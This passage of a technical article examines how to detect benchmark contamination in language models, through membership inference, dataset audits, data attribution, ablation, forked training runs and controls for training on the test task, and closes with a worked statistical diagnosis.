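The results on individual texts are poor. *CheckMIABench* (2026) compares texts that Pythia models had already been trained on with texts from the same corpus that came later in training. It first checks that the two groups can't be told apart without using the model. For models of 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, no attack reached an AUC significantly above 0.5. Stronger attacks train many reference models for comparison. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found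 that these can work on pretrained language models, but with an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings.

Weak signals can still add up over a whole benchmark. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculated how large a leak has to be before a test will find it. Suppose the test may raise a false alarm 5% of the time and should catch a real leak 80% of the time. Then

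smallest detectable share of leaked items ≈ 2.49 / (e × √m)

where m is the number of items and e is the difference between the average scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations of the unseen ones. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, e can be calculated from the AUC. For a benchmark of 500 items and a large set of clean items for comparison, this gives:

| AUC on single items | Difference e | Smallest detectable leak |
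|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 15% of items |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 31% of items |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 63% of items |
| 0.52 | 0.07 | None, even if every item leaked |

"No evidence of contamination" may therefore mean only that the test was too weak to detect it. The formula is also a rough guide. When Shihab and colleagues used it to choose small sample sizes, the error rates were off in all nine settings that had passed their validity checks.

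Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods that judge whole datasets. Across 25 models and 335 audits, only 201 verdicts were correct. One part of the study used Pythia models and samples of 2,000 documents, about the size of a benchmark. Half of the samples came from the training data:

| Method | Comparison | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
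| LLM Dataset Inference | Suspect texts against unseen texts of the same kind | 28 of 32 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Suspect texts against synthetic ones | 12 of 32 |
| CoDeC | Confidence with and without another text from the same dataset as context | 16 of 32 |

CoDeC flagged every sample, so it was right half the time. LLM Dataset Inference did well here because the unseen texts came from the same source as the training texts. On real benchmarks, the training and test questions often differ in style or difficulty, and that difference can produce a false positive. None of the three methods reliably identified which part of a benchmark a model had trained on. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot replace records of the training data.

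### Tracing a jump to training examples

Data attribution estimates how much a training example affects a model's behaviour. Most methods give each example one score, usually for the finished model. Lee and colleagues argue that such scores can miss the examples that cause a jump, because influence peaks during the jump.

Their method samples many weight settings close to a checkpoint and measures whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. In the middle of a transition, some of these settings belong to the old solution and some to the new one. If a share π belongs to the new one, the difference between the solutions contributes

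π(1 − π) × (difference in loss on example 1) × (difference in loss on example 2)

to the covariance of the two losses. Suppose the new solution lowers the loss on both examples by 2. The contribution is 1 when π is 0.5, but only 0.04 when π is 0.99. Influence should therefore peak halfway through the transition, especially for the examples on which the two solutions differ most. This argument depends on the unproven link between Bayesian learning and actual training.

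To test it, they trained a Pythia model with 14 million weights and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They measured influence between random sequences whose second half repeated the first. Influence between the repeated parts of different sequences rose abruptly as induction heads formed, while influence between the other parts did not. The heads' scores started rising slightly earlier, so the peak in influence could not have given advance warning.

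Researchers could apply the method to a suspicious jump in a benchmark score by measuring the influence of training examples at checkpoints around the jump. Contamination is likely if copies of the test questions influence the answers most. If the influence is spread across many different examples of the same type, the model has more likely learned a rule. Lee and colleagues studied patterns of tokens, so it is still unclear how well this would work on leaked tests.

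### Removing a circuit

Ablation can distinguish recall from a general rule if researchers know roughly where each is in the network. Removing a circuit that retrieves stored answers should lower the score on leaked items but not on fresh ones. Removing the circuit for a general rule should lower the score on fresh items, and also on leaked items unless the model can still answer those from memory.

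The clearest result so far is from modular addition, where the general rule depended entirely on a few frequencies. When researchers blocked the suspected retrieval signal in Qwen2.5-Math, the model still gave most of its answers, and they could not tell from ablation alone whether it had worked those answers out or retrieved them by another route. Backup components, such as spare induction heads, cause the same problem.

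### Forked runs

The most convincing test is to repeat part of the training with different data. A developer takes a checkpoint from before the jump and continues training in two branches, one with the suspect data and the other with the same amount of other text. Everything else should be identical, including the order of the data and the number of steps, which differed between the two routes in the DPO experiment on path dependence.

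If removing the data lowers the score only on the suspect items, contamination is the best explanation. If it also lowers the score on fresh items, the model learned something general from the data. Removing data can also make a model lose a general rule when nothing has leaked (ungrokking), so a third branch should remove an equal amount of similar data that nobody suspects.

Shihab and colleagues ran a small version of this test with a Pythia model of 160 million weights. They continued its training for 400 steps with 200 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, mixed into ordinary text. Each question appeared four times. For each of five random seeds, they also trained a copy without the questions, then compared both models on the added questions and on 200 others.

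Exact copies left the clearest trace, followed by paraphrases and then copies with shuffled words. Adding only the answers also seemed to leave a trace, but the clean branch showed the same change. Without that branch, ordinary drift would have looked like an effect of the leak.

Forked runs can also test when data matter. Lee and colleagues trained copies of a 3-million-weight model from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order. In each copy, they quadrupled the loss on repeated patterns during a different 500-step window. Quadrupling the loss in the earliest windows delayed induction heads or prevented stable ones from forming. Between steps 2,000 and 2,500, it made little difference. In windows after step 4,000, it made the heads form sooner, as early as step 5,000 instead of around step 7,000.

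Since the copies were identical before the intervention, the extra weight must have caused these differences. But each window had only one run, so the exact timing may not hold for other seeds. The experiment also implies that forking at the wrong checkpoint can give a misleading answer, because removing data may have little effect at one checkpoint and a large effect a few thousand steps later.

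A fork cannot undo what the model learned before the chosen checkpoint. It also requires the original training data and enough computing power to repeat the run, so usually only the model's developers can do the test unless the model is fully open.

### Practice on the test task

A model can improve abruptly on a benchmark by training on the same type of task, even if it never trains on the benchmark's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 language models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. Models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU than older models trained with the same amount of computation, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Both gaps disappeared after the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material.

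Leaked questions do not explain this pattern well. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers directly, but they gained one when the same questions appeared in MMLU's format, with lettered options. Removing the lettered options from MMLU eliminated the newer models' advantage there. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests without necessarily knowing more.

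Practice also reduced the amount of training computation at which abilities seemed to emerge. Among the older models, MMLU scores stayed near chance up to about 10²² arithmetic operations of training and then rose. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, the rise began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a seventeenth as much. A straight line fitted to scores against the logarithm of computation explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63% before fine-tuning.

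All-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain the original jump on MMLU, because the jump remained under the Brier score, a graded measure of the predicted probabilities. Part of what looks like a sudden gain in knowledge can therefore be a model learning to handle the multiple-choice format. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses a similar shift to estimate when an ability will appear without fine-tuning, by fine-tuning models that still perform at chance.

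Equal scores after fine-tuning do not prove that the models were equally capable before. The practice material for GSM8K contained about 200 million tokens of mathematics, enough to teach some of the skill as well as the format. The choice of material also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by over 16 points depending on the source of the examples.

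One proposed method needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question. It then trains on the benchmark's other questions, receiving a reward whenever its answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the original by an average of 27 points. After all the models went through this procedure, the lead almost vanished, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept an advantage.

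Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported gain came from familiarity with the task. Another possibility for Qwen on MATH-500 is that the model has stored the answers and voting among its own attempts helps it retrieve them. Wang and Heckel checked for overfitting by training on half of the questions and testing on the other half, but both halves could have leaked. They also found small gaps on AIME 2025, which is newer than Qwen2.5. This supports their explanation, although the test's 30 questions are too few to settle the matter.

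### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a model's score on a public test of 500 questions rises from 40% to 70% between two checkpoints, but its score on 500 newly written questions of the same type rises only from 39% to 43%.

The gains are 30 and 4 points, a difference of 26. The variance of an accuracy p on n questions is p(1 − p)/n, so the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.40 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.39 × 0.61 + 0.43 × 0.57) / 500] ≈ 0.043

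or 4.3 points. The difference is about six standard errors, far too large to be a matter of which questions happened to be in each test. The calculation treats the scores before and after as independent. They come from the same questions, which usually makes the true standard error smaller.

Most of the gain does not transfer to new questions. The similar scores at the first checkpoint suggest that the two tests were about equally difficult. A newly learned general rule should have raised both scores, so grokking is a poor explanation for the 26 points. The 4-point gain on the new questions has a standard error of 3.1, so it could be noise or a modest real improvement.

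It remains open whether the questions leaked or the model found a shortcut that exists only in the public test. Perhaps the correct option there is usually the longest, and the authors of the new test avoided this. The next step is to rewrite the public questions in ways that separate the two explanations:

| Version of the test | Expected score after a leak | Expected score with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
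| Public questions with new numbers and answers, correct option still longest | Near 43% | Near 70% |
| Public questions with the original answers, wrong options now longest | Near 70% | Well below 43% |
| New questions, correct option now longest | Near 43% | Near 70% |

The version with new numbers should come first, because it can expose a leak even if nobody has guessed the shortcut. It can be small, since a fall from 70% to 44% on 100 rewritten questions would be about five standard errors.

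If the score falls, the developer can search the data added between the two checkpoints and run a fork without any copies it finds. An outsider could run the truncated-question test on both checkpoints and compare the results with other model families. If the score stays near 70%, the developer should look for a shortcut by changing one feature of the questions at a time. A score in between would suggest a mixture of both.

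### When causes combine

A leak may have no visible effect until a later stage of training makes the model use it. The score then jumps during that stage, although the model stored the answers during pretraining. Anand cites work by Kocyigit and Yildirim in which fine-tuning and reinforcement learning brought back the benefit of leaked questions. The random-reward experiments on Qwen2.5 are probably another case, at least in part.

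Preference tuning could have the same effect, for instance by rewarding short, confident answers that the model can give from memory. This is an extrapolation, because most of the evidence comes from rewards for correct, incorrect or random answers.

Removing suspect examples from the preference data would not reveal such a combination, because the leak is elsewhere. A better design trains four versions of a small model, with and without the leak and with and without preference tuning. Suppose their scores on the public test are:

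| | No preference tuning | Preference tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No leak | 40% | 44% |
| Leak in pretraining | 45% | 70% |

The leak alone adds 5 points and preference tuning alone adds 4, so together they should give 49% if their effects add up. The other 21 points appear only when both are present. A developer who compared only the two models with the leak would attribute all 25 points to preference tuning.

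All four models should also be tested on new questions. If the 21-point difference appears there too, recalled answers cannot explain it. Preference tuning may instead have brought out an existing skill, as random rewards may have done in Mao and colleagues' experiments.
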